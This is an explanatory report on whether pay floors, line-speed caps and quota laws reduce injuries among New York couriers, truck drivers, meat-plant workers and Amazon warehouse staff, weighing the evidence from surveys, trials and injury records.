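From January 2027, a city law will require apps to give notice and a reason before permanently removing a courier, and to offer an appeal. The law does not stop unexplained temporary lockouts, so an app could still punish slow couriers by withholding shifts. *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Uber, Instacart and Amazon have sued the city over the law. A state bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would address speed more directly by banning unsafe and punitive algorithmic practices and protecting couriers from "coercive delivery timing requirements".

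### Injuries after the pay floor

New York couriers get hurt at more than five times the national rate, according to a survey described in CUNY SPH's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026). The workers surveyed blamed the apps' control over the pace and conditions of their work. The injury rate is strong evidence that the job remains dangerous nearly three years after the pay floor began, but it can't show whether the danger has risen or fallen, because the 2022 survey measured something different.

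The earlier 22% covers injuries over a courier's whole time on the apps. A comparison with a national rate needs a fixed period, usually a year. If couriers in the earlier survey had worked for two years on average, 22% would be very roughly 11% a year, so a later annual figure of 15% would look like an improvement even though the annual rate had risen.

The choice of national rate also matters, because the main US injury survey misses some injuries that workers would report themselves, and the average for all jobs includes millions of office workers. Most outdoor delivery work would look dangerous next to that average, whatever the pay system. A comparison with employed delivery workers in the same city would be better evidence of how the apps affect couriers' risk.

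The workforce has also changed. If apps give more of the work to people who depend on it, the average injury rate can rise even if no individual's risk changes. In the earlier survey, 67% of couriers depended on the work. If that share rose to 85% and each group's injury rate stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 22% to 25%.

Even surveys from about the same time can produce very different figures. Streetsblog NYC (2021) described an earlier survey of about 500 New York couriers, 49% of whom had been in a crash. That is more than double DCWP's injury figure, but the two surveys differed in their questions and recruitment, and a courier can crash without getting hurt.

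Deaths are easier to count, but there are too few to judge the policy by. The news outlet Documented reports that at least ten couriers died on New York's streets in 2024, the first full year of the pay minimum, compared with seven in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The city could run a better test with trip records, which it obtained from the apps by subpoena for its first study. If the pay floor reduced hurrying, couriers should have taken longer on similar routes after December 2023. Grocery couriers could serve as a comparison group because the minimum did not cover them until January 2026. Researchers could also match the trip records to crashes and calculate injuries per trip.

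### Truck drivers' pay and crashes

*Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) examines a large US trucking company that raised wages by an average of 39.1% in February 1997. Crashes became less frequent among drivers who worked there both before and after the raise, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better drivers. Higher pay also kept more of the older, experienced drivers at the company. But the study covers only one company, and other changes there could have contributed to the drop in crashes.

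The carrier still paid by the mile, so the higher rate also increased the reward for speeding. Crashes did not rise, probably because drivers had a better job to lose and became more careful. In New York, fear of losing a better-paid job may instead lead couriers to hurry, since an app can remove them for being slow.

Research on working hours gives some support to paying drivers for waiting. *Safe rates and unpaid labour* (Kudo and Belzer, 2019) found that US long-haul drivers who were paid for non-driving work tended to work fewer hours. *Why do long distance truck drivers work extremely long hours?* (Belzer and Sedo, 2018) found that drivers on low rates worked long hours to reach a target income, and that sufficiently high rates led them to work less. Fewer hours should mean less fatigue, but neither result measures crashes directly.

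The US National Academies reviewed the question for a 2024 report on drivers' pay and working conditions. Their *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) could not estimate the effect of pay directly because no public data show how each carrier pays its drivers. Pay data alone would not be enough, because a carrier in good financial health, or one whose managers care about safety, may choose a different pay system and also have fewer crashes.

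The researchers instead examined 1,365 large carriers from 2009 to 2022, comparing those that employed their drivers with those that hired owner-operators along with their trucks. Owner-operators receive more per mile but must pay for their trucks. The table shows how fleets made up entirely of owner-operators differed from fleets of employees, after adjustments for size, type of freight, miles driven and other factors.

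| | Fleets of owner-operators |
|---|---|
| Hours-of-service violations | 32% more |
| Vehicle maintenance violations | 27% more |
| Unsafe-driving violations | No clear difference |
| Injury crashes | About 5% fewer |
| Crashes that required a tow | 7% fewer |
| Fatal crashes | No clear difference |

Owner-operators broke more rules but had slightly fewer injury crashes. They may have more experience or drive safer routes, and they have a strong reason not to wreck a truck they own. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how pay affects safety, but it suggests that violations are not a reliable substitute for injury data.

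More than 70% of the variation in crash rates came from lasting differences between carriers, and the rest from changes within carriers over time. Something about how a carrier operates therefore affects its crashes. Pay may be part of it, but so may training, routes and the age of the trucks.

### Australia's Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal

Australia created a tribunal in 2012 to set pay and conditions for truck drivers on safety grounds. It could cover self-employed drivers as well as employees and impose duties on the companies whose goods they carried. Its first order, which took effect in May 2014, required written contracts for self-employed drivers, payment within 30 days and safe driving plans for long trips, but did not set minimum rates.

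The second order set hourly and per-kilometre minimum pay rates for self-employed drivers who worked long distances or delivered to supermarkets. The tribunal planned to start it on 4 April 2016, but a court delay meant it took effect on 7 April.

Many Australian owner-drivers opposed the minimum rates meant to protect them. They feared that customers would switch to larger firms, whose employed drivers the order did not cover. They also often accepted low rates on return trips rather than drive home empty, and a full minimum rate could price them out of that work. New York's apps rationed shifts when couriers became more expensive, but Australian customers could have replaced the owner-drivers entirely.

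Parliament voted to abolish the tribunal on 18 April, and it closed three days later. The minimum rates had lasted two weeks, which was far too short to affect crash statistics.

Both sides of the argument over the tribunal therefore relied on forecasts. The government cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that the two orders would have a net cost to the economy of more than A$2 billion over 15 years. The Transport Workers' Union cited the same review's estimate of a 28% reduction in truck crashes. The 2014 order alone could not have tested the effect of minimum rates.

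Australia returned to the idea in 2024, when a new law let the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, set minimum standards for self-employed truckers and for gig workers with little control over their work. In November 2025 Uber Eats, DoorDash and the Transport Workers' Union agreed on pay of at least A$31.30 an hour for couriers from July 2026, along with accident insurance, and asked the Commission to approve the deal. The pay floor's effect on hurrying will depend on whether couriers still earn more by finishing orders sooner.

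### South Korea's Safe Rates

South Korea kept its minimum freight rates long enough to collect some evidence. From January 2020 to December 2022, the Safe Rates system set minimum prices for carrying shipping containers and cement. A committee that included shippers, transport companies and truckers agreed on the rates each year, and firms that paid less could be fined up to 5 million won (about $4,000). The system covered about 26,000 of the country's roughly 420,000 commercial trucks, and most of the drivers it covered were self-employed.

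The Korea Transport Institute, a government-funded research body, found that drivers worked less while the system was in force. The transport ministry, which opposed making it permanent, pointed to an increase in crashes involving tractor units, the trucks that pull containers and cement trailers.

| | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly hours, container drivers | 292 | 277 | Down 5% |
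| Monthly hours, cement drivers | 376 | 333 | Down 11% |
| Crashes involving tractor units | 690 | 745 | Up 8% |
| Deaths in those crashes | 21 | 30 | Up 43% |

The shorter hours fit the theory that better-paid drivers can afford to stop sooner. But cement drivers still worked about 77 hours a week, enough to cause serious fatigue.

The crash figures are weak evidence that the system failed. They include tractor units that carried other freight, and they don't account for distance driven. With numbers this small, both increases could be due to chance. But the figures are evidence against a large safety benefit, since a big fall in crashes among the covered trucks would probably have shown up in the total.

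Truckers went on strike twice in 2022 to extend the system. The government ordered some of them back to work during the second strike, and the rates lapsed at the end of the year. After a change of government, the National Assembly voted in 2025 to restore the rates for three years from January 2026, again for containers and cement.

The gap gives researchers an unusual chance to test whether minimum rates prevent crashes. If they do, the covered trucks should have become safer relative to other trucks in 2020, lost some of that advantage in 2023 and regained it in 2026. Few unrelated events would produce the same pattern. A convincing comparison would need crashes per kilometre for each type of freight, and data on drivers' hours and speeds to show whether any improvement came from less fatigue or less hurrying.

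## Line-speed limits in poultry and pork plants

US rules cap the speed of slaughter lines, generally at 140 chickens a minute and 1,106 hogs an hour. The caps exist so that food inspectors can check every carcass. They don't limit how much each worker handles, because a plant can run the same line with fewer people. In studies the government funded and published in 2025, 81% of the poultry workers assessed and 46% of the pork workers were at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders. The risk was higher for workers who handled more pieces a minute, but it had no consistent link to line speed.

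### Why the limits exist

Federal law requires government inspectors to examine the carcass of every bird and hog that a plant slaughters for sale. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, therefore bases its limits on how fast inspectors can work. At 140 birds a minute, the inspector at the end of the line has 0.43 seconds for each bird. At 1,106 hogs an hour, a carcass passes every 3.3 seconds.

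Under older poultry systems, inspectors look for defects themselves and tell employees what to trim. Two of these systems limit chicken lines to 35 and 91 birds a minute. FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014) created a voluntary system in which plant employees sort and trim the birds first, so the inspector can check each one faster. Plants in this newer system have a limit of 140 birds a minute. Poultry workers had appealed to the White House to stop the change, according to ScienceBlogs' *Poultry workers appeal to White House, USDA must abandon new poultry slaughter* (2014).

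Some plants are allowed to run faster. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) explains that 20 plants from an earlier pilot kept permission to run at up to 175 birds a minute. In 2018 the agency began offering waivers to other plants, and it had granted 53 by April 2020. FSIS supported the higher speed with evidence on food safety, including a study that found no significant increase in salmonella at the faster plants.

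FSIS measures line speed at its inspector's station on the evisceration line, where the plant removes the birds' organs. Much of the hardest manual work happens elsewhere. Before evisceration, "live hang" workers lift live chickens onto moving shackles. After the carcasses are chilled, other workers rehang them, cut them up, debone them and pack the meat. These later lines can run at different speeds, which the limit doesn't directly control.

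### Line speed and job pace

A worker's job pace is the number of birds or pieces that they handle each minute. When workers share a line equally,

job pace = line speed / number of workers doing the job

| Birds per minute on the line | Workers | Birds per worker per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 4 | 35 |
| 175 | 4 | 44 |
| 175 | 5 | 35 |
| 140 | 3 | 47 |

A plant that speeds up from 140 to 175 birds per minute can keep job pace at 35 birds per minute per worker by adding a fifth worker. If a plant instead stays at 140, it needs no waiver, but losing one of its four workers raises job pace to about 47, the highest in the table.

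Plants can also process more birds by working longer. A line running at 175 birds a minute processes 84,000 birds in an eight-hour shift without stops. At 140 birds a minute, the same number takes ten hours, so a speed cap may lengthen the working day instead of reducing the total number of movements a worker makes.

### How the poultry study measured risk

The *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,047 workers at 11 plants between November 2023 and April 2024. A team from the University of California, San Francisco, carried out the research with funding from FSIS.

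The researchers compared plants that ran at about 140 birds a minute with others that ran at up to 175. They would have learned more by observing each plant at two speeds, but the plants could not arrange this. In a cross-sectional study like this one, which compares different workplaces at roughly one point in time, differences in equipment, management or workforce can hide or imitate an effect of speed. All 11 plants also held waivers, so the study had no ordinary plants for comparison, and none that ran much below 140.

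To assess the risk of injury, the team filmed workers and attached sensors to some of their forearms to measure muscle activity. It then calculated a score based on a limit from ACGIH, a non-profit organisation that publishes recommended limits for workplace hazards:

risk score = peak hand force / highest recommended force for that level of hand activity

Force and hand activity are both rated from 0 to 10. Hand activity depends on how often the hands exert force and for how much of the time. At an activity level of 3, the highest recommended force is 3.9, so a worker who uses a force of 7.8 scores 2 (7.8 divided by 3.9). A faster pace raises hand activity, which lowers the highest recommended force, so the score rises even if each cut or lift takes the same effort.

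The researchers count a score above 1 as high risk. They report how the score related to carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful compression of a nerve at the wrist, in research that followed 4,321 workers, mostly in manufacturing.

| Risk score | Risk of carpal tunnel syndrome, compared with the least exposed workers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 2.0 | 3.2 times |

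The risk has already doubled at a score of 1, so that score is not safe. At a score of 2, the job would account for about 69% of carpal tunnel cases among exposed workers, because (3.2 − 1) / 3.2 = 0.69.

The finding that 81% of workers were at high risk is based on fewer than 500 of the 1,047 workers in the study. Only 277 wore the sensors. For others they had filmed, the researchers estimated hand force from data on colleagues in the same job at the same plant, adjusting for age and sex. A high score forecasts injury but does not show that a worker already has one.

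### What the poultry study found

Harris-Adamson and colleagues divided the plants into three groups by line speed and the workers into three groups by job pace relative to others doing the same job. The pain figures cover moderate to severe work-related pain in the upper limbs during the previous year.

| | Average risk score | Workers who reported pain |
|---|---|---|
| Line speed of 145 or less | 1.4 | 48% |
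| Line speed between 145 and 175 | 1.2 | 39% |
| Line speed of 175 | 1.4 | 47% |
| Low job pace | 1.1 | 41% |
| Medium job pace | 1.2 | 43% |
| High job pace | 1.3 | 40% |

The risk score rose with job pace, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The slowest and fastest lines had almost the same average score. But that comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.2, and the gap between low and high job pace was only 0.24, so line speed could still have an effect almost as large as the one found for job pace.

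Staffing explains much of the similarity between fast and slow plants. The next table shows the averages for live hang. The study measured job pace on the workers it filmed, so the figures don't exactly equal line speed divided by staff. The last row uses the study's estimate that each live-hang worker should handle no more than 20.2 birds a minute to keep their risk score below 1.

| Live hang | Plants at 145 or less | Plants at 175 |
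|---|---|---|
| Birds per minute on the live-hang line | 149 | 182 |
| Workers on the line | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Birds per worker per minute | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Workers needed for a pace of 20.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

The faster plants had enough extra workers to keep job pace from rising, but both groups were more than one worker short of the recommended level. At 27.8 birds a minute, a worker lifts more than 13,000 live chickens in eight hours, not counting breaks.

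The official line speed can be a poor guide to the pace of other jobs. Plants with the fastest evisceration lines ran their lines for rehanging birds after the chiller at about 100 birds a minute, compared with 113 at the slowest plants. But in jobs that involved cutting breasts, shoulders and wings, the faster plants did not add enough staff to bring job pace down to the level of the slower plants. A faster line therefore probably did mean faster work in some jobs, although the overall average does not show this.

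Workers with a high job pace reported no more pain than those with a low one, which is harder to explain. Either pace has little effect on pain at the paces found in these plants, or the survey missed many workers who had been hurt by the pace and quit. Average annual turnover was 86% in 2023 at the seven plants that provided figures. For example, if 50 of 100 workers in a fast job developed pain and 20 of those quit, while 40 of 100 in a slower job developed pain and five of those quit, a survey of the remaining workers would find pain in 38% of the fast group and 37% of the slower one.

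In the study's summary, 40% of all workers reported moderate to severe pain, but in its detailed results the figure is 45% (380 of 840). About 70% had felt some pain or discomfort when they started at the plant, and nearly a quarter of those still had it.

Small numbers also limit the results for individual jobs. Among workers who stacked boxes, 10 of 25 at the fastest plants reported moderate to severe back pain, compared with 3 of 20 at the slowest. After adjustments, the odds were 3.4 times as high at the fastest plants, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 17.8. This comparison is too imprecise to show whether faster lines hurt stackers' backs.

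The team also measured peracetic acid, an irritant that plants use to kill bacteria. Concentrations exceeded a recommended short-term limit in 13 of the 61 jobs sampled and had no clear relationship to line speed.

Earlier research gives more direct evidence of injury. Harris-Adamson and colleagues describe two evaluations in which the safety institute NIOSH tested poultry workers' nerves instead of relying on reports of pain. Both found high rates of carpal tunnel syndrome, and NIOSH linked the condition to hand activity and force. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that rates of back pain and shoulder injuries differed among three poultry employers, and suggested that line speed and work pace might explain the differences.

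### The pork plants that ran at two speeds

The pork study had a stronger design. *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 574 workers in 78 jobs at six plants. Each plant ran at 1,106 hogs an hour in one week and at its own higher speed in another, in random order. This let the researchers compare the same workers at both speeds, which removes most of the differences between plants that complicate the poultry results.

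At the higher speeds, 46% of the workers evaluated were at high risk, ranging from 22% at one plant to 64% at another. Going faster significantly raised the risk at one plant and lowered it at another, with no clear change at the other four. At one plant, 27% of workers moved from low to high risk in the faster week and 3% moved from high to low. At another plant running at a similar speed, 9% moved to high risk and 24% to low.

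The researchers asked managers to keep staffing at the usual level for each line speed, but plants could still change it between the two weeks. The plant where risk fell had the lowest average job pace in most areas. Across all six plants, each extra piece a minute raised a worker's odds of being at high risk by 7%, so five extra pieces a minute would raise them by about 40%.

Risk scores also rose more at plants whose higher speed was at least 1,300 hogs an hour than at plants that stayed below that speed. The lack of a clear effect at most plants is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at speeds much higher than those studied.

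Pain did increase with line speed in this study, with the odds that a worker reported moderate to severe upper-limb pain rising 31% for each additional 100 hogs an hour. From a starting share of 43% of workers, that would be an increase to about 50%. But the question covered the previous 12 months, so one week at a different speed could hardly have changed the answers. The result probably reflects differences between the six plants, which makes it less convincing than the comparison of risk scores.

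These plants may also have been safer than most, because the trial excluded any plant that had received a safety citation from OSHA in the previous three years. Managers knew when the researchers were coming and may have avoided running short of staff that week. If speed limits were removed everywhere, the change would also apply to plants with worse safety records and no researchers observing them.

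### How industry and unions use the findings

The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed and Worker* emphasises that line speed did not influence risk at the poultry plants. It acknowledges that job pace did influence risk, and says that plants offset this by adding enough workers. But the extra workers only kept risk at the faster plants about level with risk at the slower ones, where most people already exceeded the recommended limit. According to Agri-Pulse's *Poultry, swine line workers face increased risk of injury, studies say*, the council used the study to call for faster lines.

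The pork industry has a weaker case. The study found a significant increase in risk at one plant, as well as the association with pain, but Pork Business' *Pork Plant Line Speed Plan Provides Needed Certainty for U.S. Producers* reports that there were no statistically significant associations between line speed and risk to workers. The president of the National Pork Producers Council was more careful, saying in Pork Business' *NPPC Welcomes Line Speeds Study Results, Encourages FSIS to Make Program Permanent* that line speed is "not a leading factor" in worker safety. That is consistent with the results on job pace, but line speed could still cause injuries without being the leading cause.

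Unions and other worker advocates fear that faster lines will cause more injuries, according to the Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk*. The high risk scores support their view that the work is already too dangerous. The studies also support the argument that faster lines will raise the risk wherever plants fail to add enough workers or slow down the later lines. They don't support the claim that any increase in line speed raises risk, since one pork plant sped up and reduced it.

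### Injury records at plants with waivers

Injury records provide a separate check on the risk scores. The California Department of Public Health's *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates* (2026) used reports to OSHA from 135 poultry plants across the country, 44 of which had received waivers. Plants with waivers had higher average injury rates in every year from 2017 to 2023.

The plants that received line-speed waivers in the round FSIS began in 2018 already had higher injury rates than the other plants in 2017. Those waivers therefore can't explain the gap in that year, although some of the plants may have been in the earlier pilot and already running faster. The companies that sought waivers may already have demanded faster work, or their plants may have reported injuries more completely. Injury rates fell in both groups over the period, with no obvious surge after the waivers.

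In records of individual injuries from 2023, small repetitive movements caused 17% of production workers' injuries at plants with waivers (104 of 595) and 8% at other plants (76 of 921). The department gives much higher shares, 53% and 34%, because it counts only injuries from overexertion and similar bodily strain. On either basis, the difference is too large to be due to chance alone, and fast, repetitive work would be expected to cause this type of injury.

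But these are shares of injuries, not rates per worker, and the department had no data on actual line speeds or job pace. Official logs also miss many injuries, and an algorithm assigned the causes from written descriptions. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2025 poultry study, though the two analyses use different data.

A better analysis would measure whether the gap between the two groups widened after each plant sped up. The researchers could not do this because they did not know when each plant had received its waiver. FSIS could supply those dates, along with the speeds from its own inspections. Plants would still need to provide staffing records to separate the effect of a faster line from that of having too few workers.

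### The 2021 ruling and the trial that followed

A 2019 FSIS rule created a voluntary inspection system for pork plants and removed the line-speed limit for plants that joined. The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that represents many slaughterhouse workers, sued. On 31 March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule that removed the limit.

The court found that FSIS had invited public comment on worker safety and then failed to consider the comments, which made its decision "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for a decision without adequate reasons. The court did not decide that faster lines were dangerous. FSIS argued that it had no power to regulate worker safety. The court replied that the agency had previously accepted that it could at least consider the effects on workers, and had not explained why it had changed its position. The rule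 also required plants to submit yearly statements about their worker-safety programmes, which was hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that it had no power in this area.

The limit of 1,106 hogs an hour returned on 30 June 2021. That November, FSIS announced a trial in which plants could run faster while it collected data on workers. Six plants received waivers in 2022, with maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450 hogs an hour (FSIS 2026, proposal for pork). Together they slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs in 2024. The agency found that the first data were too weak to show how speed affected workers, so in February 2024 it changed the waivers to allow the more detailed study.

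A branch of the same union also sued over the poultry waivers. In July 2022 FSIS responded by requiring plants with waivers to submit worker-safety data every month, and the union dropped the case in 2023.

In March 2025, two months after the studies came out, the Department of Agriculture extended the waivers and announced that it would propose higher speeds for all plants in the newer inspection systems. It also stopped requiring plants to submit worker-safety data. Plants still have to keep injury records for OSHA, but the government no longer receives monthly data that it could have used to track injuries at the plants with the fastest lines.

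### The February 2026 proposals

FSIS published proposals for both industries on 19 February 2026.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 140 a minute, or up to 175 with a waiver | 175 a minute |
| Turkeys | 55 a minute | 60 a minute |
| Hogs | 1,106 an hour, unless the plant has a waiver | No fixed limit |
| Yearly statement on worker safety | Required | No longer required |

The proposals apply to plants in the newer inspection systems. Inspectors could still order a plant to slow down if they could not examine every carcass properly or if the plant lost control of food safety. They would have no similar power if a line had too few workers. FSIS's midrange estimates of annual net benefits are about $253 million for the pork proposal and $184 million for the poultry proposal. In *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry*, the Meat Institute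 welcomed the plans as a way to increase production and lower prices.

Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December 2026. If neither has, the limits of 140 birds per minute and 1,106 hogs per hour remain in force, and plants with waivers can still exceed them.

The agency seems to have prepared for another lawsuit. It now states plainly that it has no authority over plant employees' safety, which is OSHA's responsibility, and dropping the yearly statements would remove the inconsistency that the court criticised. But in the poultry proposal, FSIS also cites the 2025 study in support of faster lines, saying it concluded that they are "not associated with increased risk of musculoskeletal disorder". FSIS leaves out the study's advice that, before speeding up, plants should add staff or slow the later lines. A court could ask why the agency relied on one part of the study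 and not the other.

### Does a line cap protect workers without a staffing rule?

A cap on line speed by itself gives workers little protection. At the poultry plants closest to the limit of 140 birds per minute, the average risk score was 1.4, well above the recommended maximum. These plants met or nearly met the cap, but they could still choose how many people to put on each job because no federal rule sets a minimum number of workers on a line. OSHA has published guidelines on preventing strain injuries in meat and poultry plants since 1993, but they don't set a legal limit on job pace.

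The cap helps limit job pace when a plant can't or won't hire. A plant that goes from 140 to 175 birds a minute needs 25% more people in each manual job to keep each worker's pace the same, unless it slows the later lines or uses machines. With turnover as high as 86% a year, it may struggle to find them, and there may be no room for them beside the line. In such a plant, raising the cap would probably raise job pace, even though the studies found no general link between the two.

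Keeping the cap could replace some of the risk from faster lines with risk from longer hours. In the poultry study, 61% of workers at the slowest plants said they typically worked overtime, compared with 34% at the fastest. But the two groups reported almost the same average hours, so the evidence is mixed.

A limit on job pace would address the problem more directly. For each job, the rule could be

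maximum line speed = maximum safe job pace × number of workers present

Under a limit of 20.2 birds a minute per worker, the study's estimate for live hang, a plant could run a line at 141 birds a minute with seven workers and 181 with nine. If one of the seven were absent, the plant would have to slow the line to 121. Short-staffing a job would then reduce the employer's production, whereas now the remaining workers have to handle the extra birds. An inspector could check compliance by timing the line and counting the workers beside it.

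Such a rule would be harder to write than a single cap. The poultry researchers assessed 30 tasks and the pork researchers 78, and the safe pace for each also depends on force. A sharper knife reduces the force a worker needs, so it can make a faster pace acceptable, while a heavier bird could require a slower one. Regulators could start with the jobs that involve the most strain and allow a higher limit where a plant's measurements show that better tools or machines justify it.

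The estimates of safe job pace come from a model, and nobody has published a test of whether injuries fall when plants follow them. FSIS could test this by attaching staffing conditions to further line-speed waivers. It could require a randomly chosen group of plants to hire enough workers to meet a job-pace limit, let the other plants set their own staffing, and record injuries, nerve damage and resignations in both groups for several years.

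## Amazon warehouses and the laws on quotas

Amazon's US warehouses record injuries at a higher rate than other warehouses, although the rate has fallen since 2019. At least five states require large warehouses to tell workers their quotas, the productivity targets they can be disciplined for missing. Unlike a job-pace limit in a meat plant, these laws don't set a maximum pace. New York and Minnesota also require warehouses to find and reduce the hazards that cause strain injuries. No published study shows whether any of these laws has reduced injuries.

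### How Amazon measures pace

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people at over 1,000 US warehouses, according to *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). Stowers put goods into storage, pickers take them out when a customer orders, and packers box them. Most of these workers scan items as they go, and software uses the scans to track their pace.

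- **Rate** is the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. Workers told the committee about targets of up to 350 items an hour for stowing, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages with a machine.
- **Takt time** is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and another seven.
- **Idle time** is time when a worker is inactive or logged off without a reason that Amazon accepts.

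At 600 packages an hour, a worker seals one every six seconds. That comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

The worker with the 13-second target said that time spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine counted against his average. If he left his station for six minutes, he would have to average 11.7 seconds per scan for the rest of the hour to meet the target. A packer near St. Louis had a card that allowed 37 seconds per box, whether the box held one item or 30. For a box of 20 items, that is less than two seconds per item, even before taping and labelling.

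Workers at some sites can see their rate on a screen throughout the shift, and kiosks show how they rank against colleagues. One manager messaged a packer that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and ranked 8th out of 63. Workers said they got no bonus for a high rate, but automated systems could start disciplinary action over a low one.

Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and found that the tracking system's record did not always match the work people had done, so someone had to correct it. For example, a picker who stops to clear a blocked aisle may appear idle until a manager enters the reason. Workers also developed what they called "tricks" to cope with the system.

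Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. A spokesperson told KQED that the company compares each worker's performance over a long period with the whole site's team, and that workers can check their own performance at any time. In a 2020 letter to members of Congress, Amazon denied using quotas but described "target performance expectations".

A target based on colleagues' performance can be harder for workers to cope with than a fixed one. Suppose a warehouse warns anyone who falls below 80% of the site's average. If the average is 300 items an hour, the cut-off is 240. If everyone then works 10% faster, the cut-off rises to 264 and the same people are still below it. As with couriers' deadlines, a worker who speeds up to avoid a warning makes the target harder for everyone else to meet.

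### Do robots make the work safer?

In a conventional warehouse, pickers walk between shelves. At Amazon's robotic sites, machines carry tall shelving units to pickers, who stand at a workstation. The pickers walk less but spend more of their time reaching, twisting and lifting. If a picker spends 20 seconds walking to each item and 10 seconds picking it, they pick 120 items an hour. Without the walk, a picker working at the same speed picks 360 an hour and so makes three times as many reaches.

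*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, is the best-known academic study of the question. It compares injury records from Amazon fulfilment centres, which store and pack goods, with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

Whether that means more injuries overall depends on the starting mix. If a share s of injuries is severe, the total rises when

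0.77 × (1 − s) > 0.40 × s

which is true whenever s is below about 66%. A site where half of injuries were severe would go from 100 injuries to 118.5, but severe ones would fall from 50 to 30. The effect on health depends on how bad the additional injuries are. A mild strain that recurs for years can do more damage than an injury that heals after a week off work.

The news organisation Reveal had earlier reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at conventional ones. This simple comparison did not adjust for other ways the warehouses may differ, such as size, age and the speed of the orders they handle. The academic study is stronger evidence because it tries to account for such differences, although it also relies on Amazon's records of how severe each injury was.

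Research on factories has found a clearer benefit from robots. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) found, in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, that greater use of robots in US industry was associated with fewer injuries. A welding robot takes over a dangerous task, whereas a robot that carries shelves to a worker gives that person more of the same task to do.

Amazon now uses both types. In its safety report for 2025, Amazon says its Robin and Cardinal robots sort, lift and place packages, and Proteus moves heavy carts. These machines should reduce strain directly, as long as Amazon doesn't respond by raising the rate in the remaining manual jobs. Musculoskeletal disorders still account for more than half of Amazon's recordable injuries.

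### Amazon's injury rate compared with other warehouses

US employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid, and large warehouses send their totals to OSHA each year. The usual measure is

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The table shows the committee's calculations for Amazon's warehouses, alongside the national average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees.

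| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with the average for large warehouses, but that average mostly reflects its own warehouses. In 2023, the company ran 168 of the 255 warehouses with at least 1,000 employees and employed nearly 80% of their workers. The comparison made Amazon's 2022 rate look close to average, even though most of its warehouses had fewer than 1,000 employees. The average rate for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8 in 2023, and the committee found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of non-Amazon warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

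Warehouse size may still matter. If Amazon's large sites had the same injury rate as its warehouses overall, 6.54, and employed 80% of the workers at large warehouses, the other large warehouses would need an implausibly low rate of about 0.8 to bring the average for all large warehouses down to 5.4. Amazon's large sites probably have lower rates than its small ones, or the two government datasets don't match well. The fairest comparison would be between Amazon and non-Amazon warehouses of similar size that do similar work.

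For 2024, the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries was nearly twice that of other warehouses. The centre is a coalition of unions, but it used the data that Amazon sent to OSHA. It also calculated that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers and accounted for 56% of serious injuries, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *‘Get back to work’*. The two findings agree:

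(56 / 39) / (44 / 61) = 1.99

Amazon reports that its recordable injury rate in US warehousing in 2025 was 39% lower than in 2019 and 16% lower than in 2024. Based on the committee's figure of 9.01 for 2019, the rate was about 6.5 in 2024 and 5.5 in 2025. The 2024 rate was almost the same as the 2023 rate, so most of the recent improvement seems to have come in 2025. No comparable 2025 rate for non-Amazon warehouses has been published yet.

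Much of the disagreement about Amazon's progress comes from the choice of starting year. Its injury rate fell 27% from 2019, an unusually bad year, to 2023, but less than 1% from 2020 to 2023. In 2021 the company promised to halve its rate by 2025. Unions measure that promise from 2020, which makes the goal about 3.3 injuries per 100 workers. Amazon's estimated 2025 rate for warehouses is well above that.

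Amazon also emphasises injuries that cause lost time, which fell 79% in its US warehouses over six years. This measure leaves out injured workers whom the company moves to lighter duties instead of sending home. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found 5.1 injuries that led to lighter duties per 100 Amazon workers in 2023, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses, according to The Nation (2024). Lighter work can help someone recover, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of bad treatment. But offering it more often would reduce lost-time injuries even if just as many people got hurt.

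Amazon told the magazine that the reporting categories were "subjective" and that competitors file their injuries under different industry codes. The different codes could matter if a rival reports dangerous warehouse jobs as retail or delivery work. The committee raised the opposite concern, that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics keep some injuries off the record by delaying outside medical care. Both problems affect the comparison, and public data can't show which is larger.

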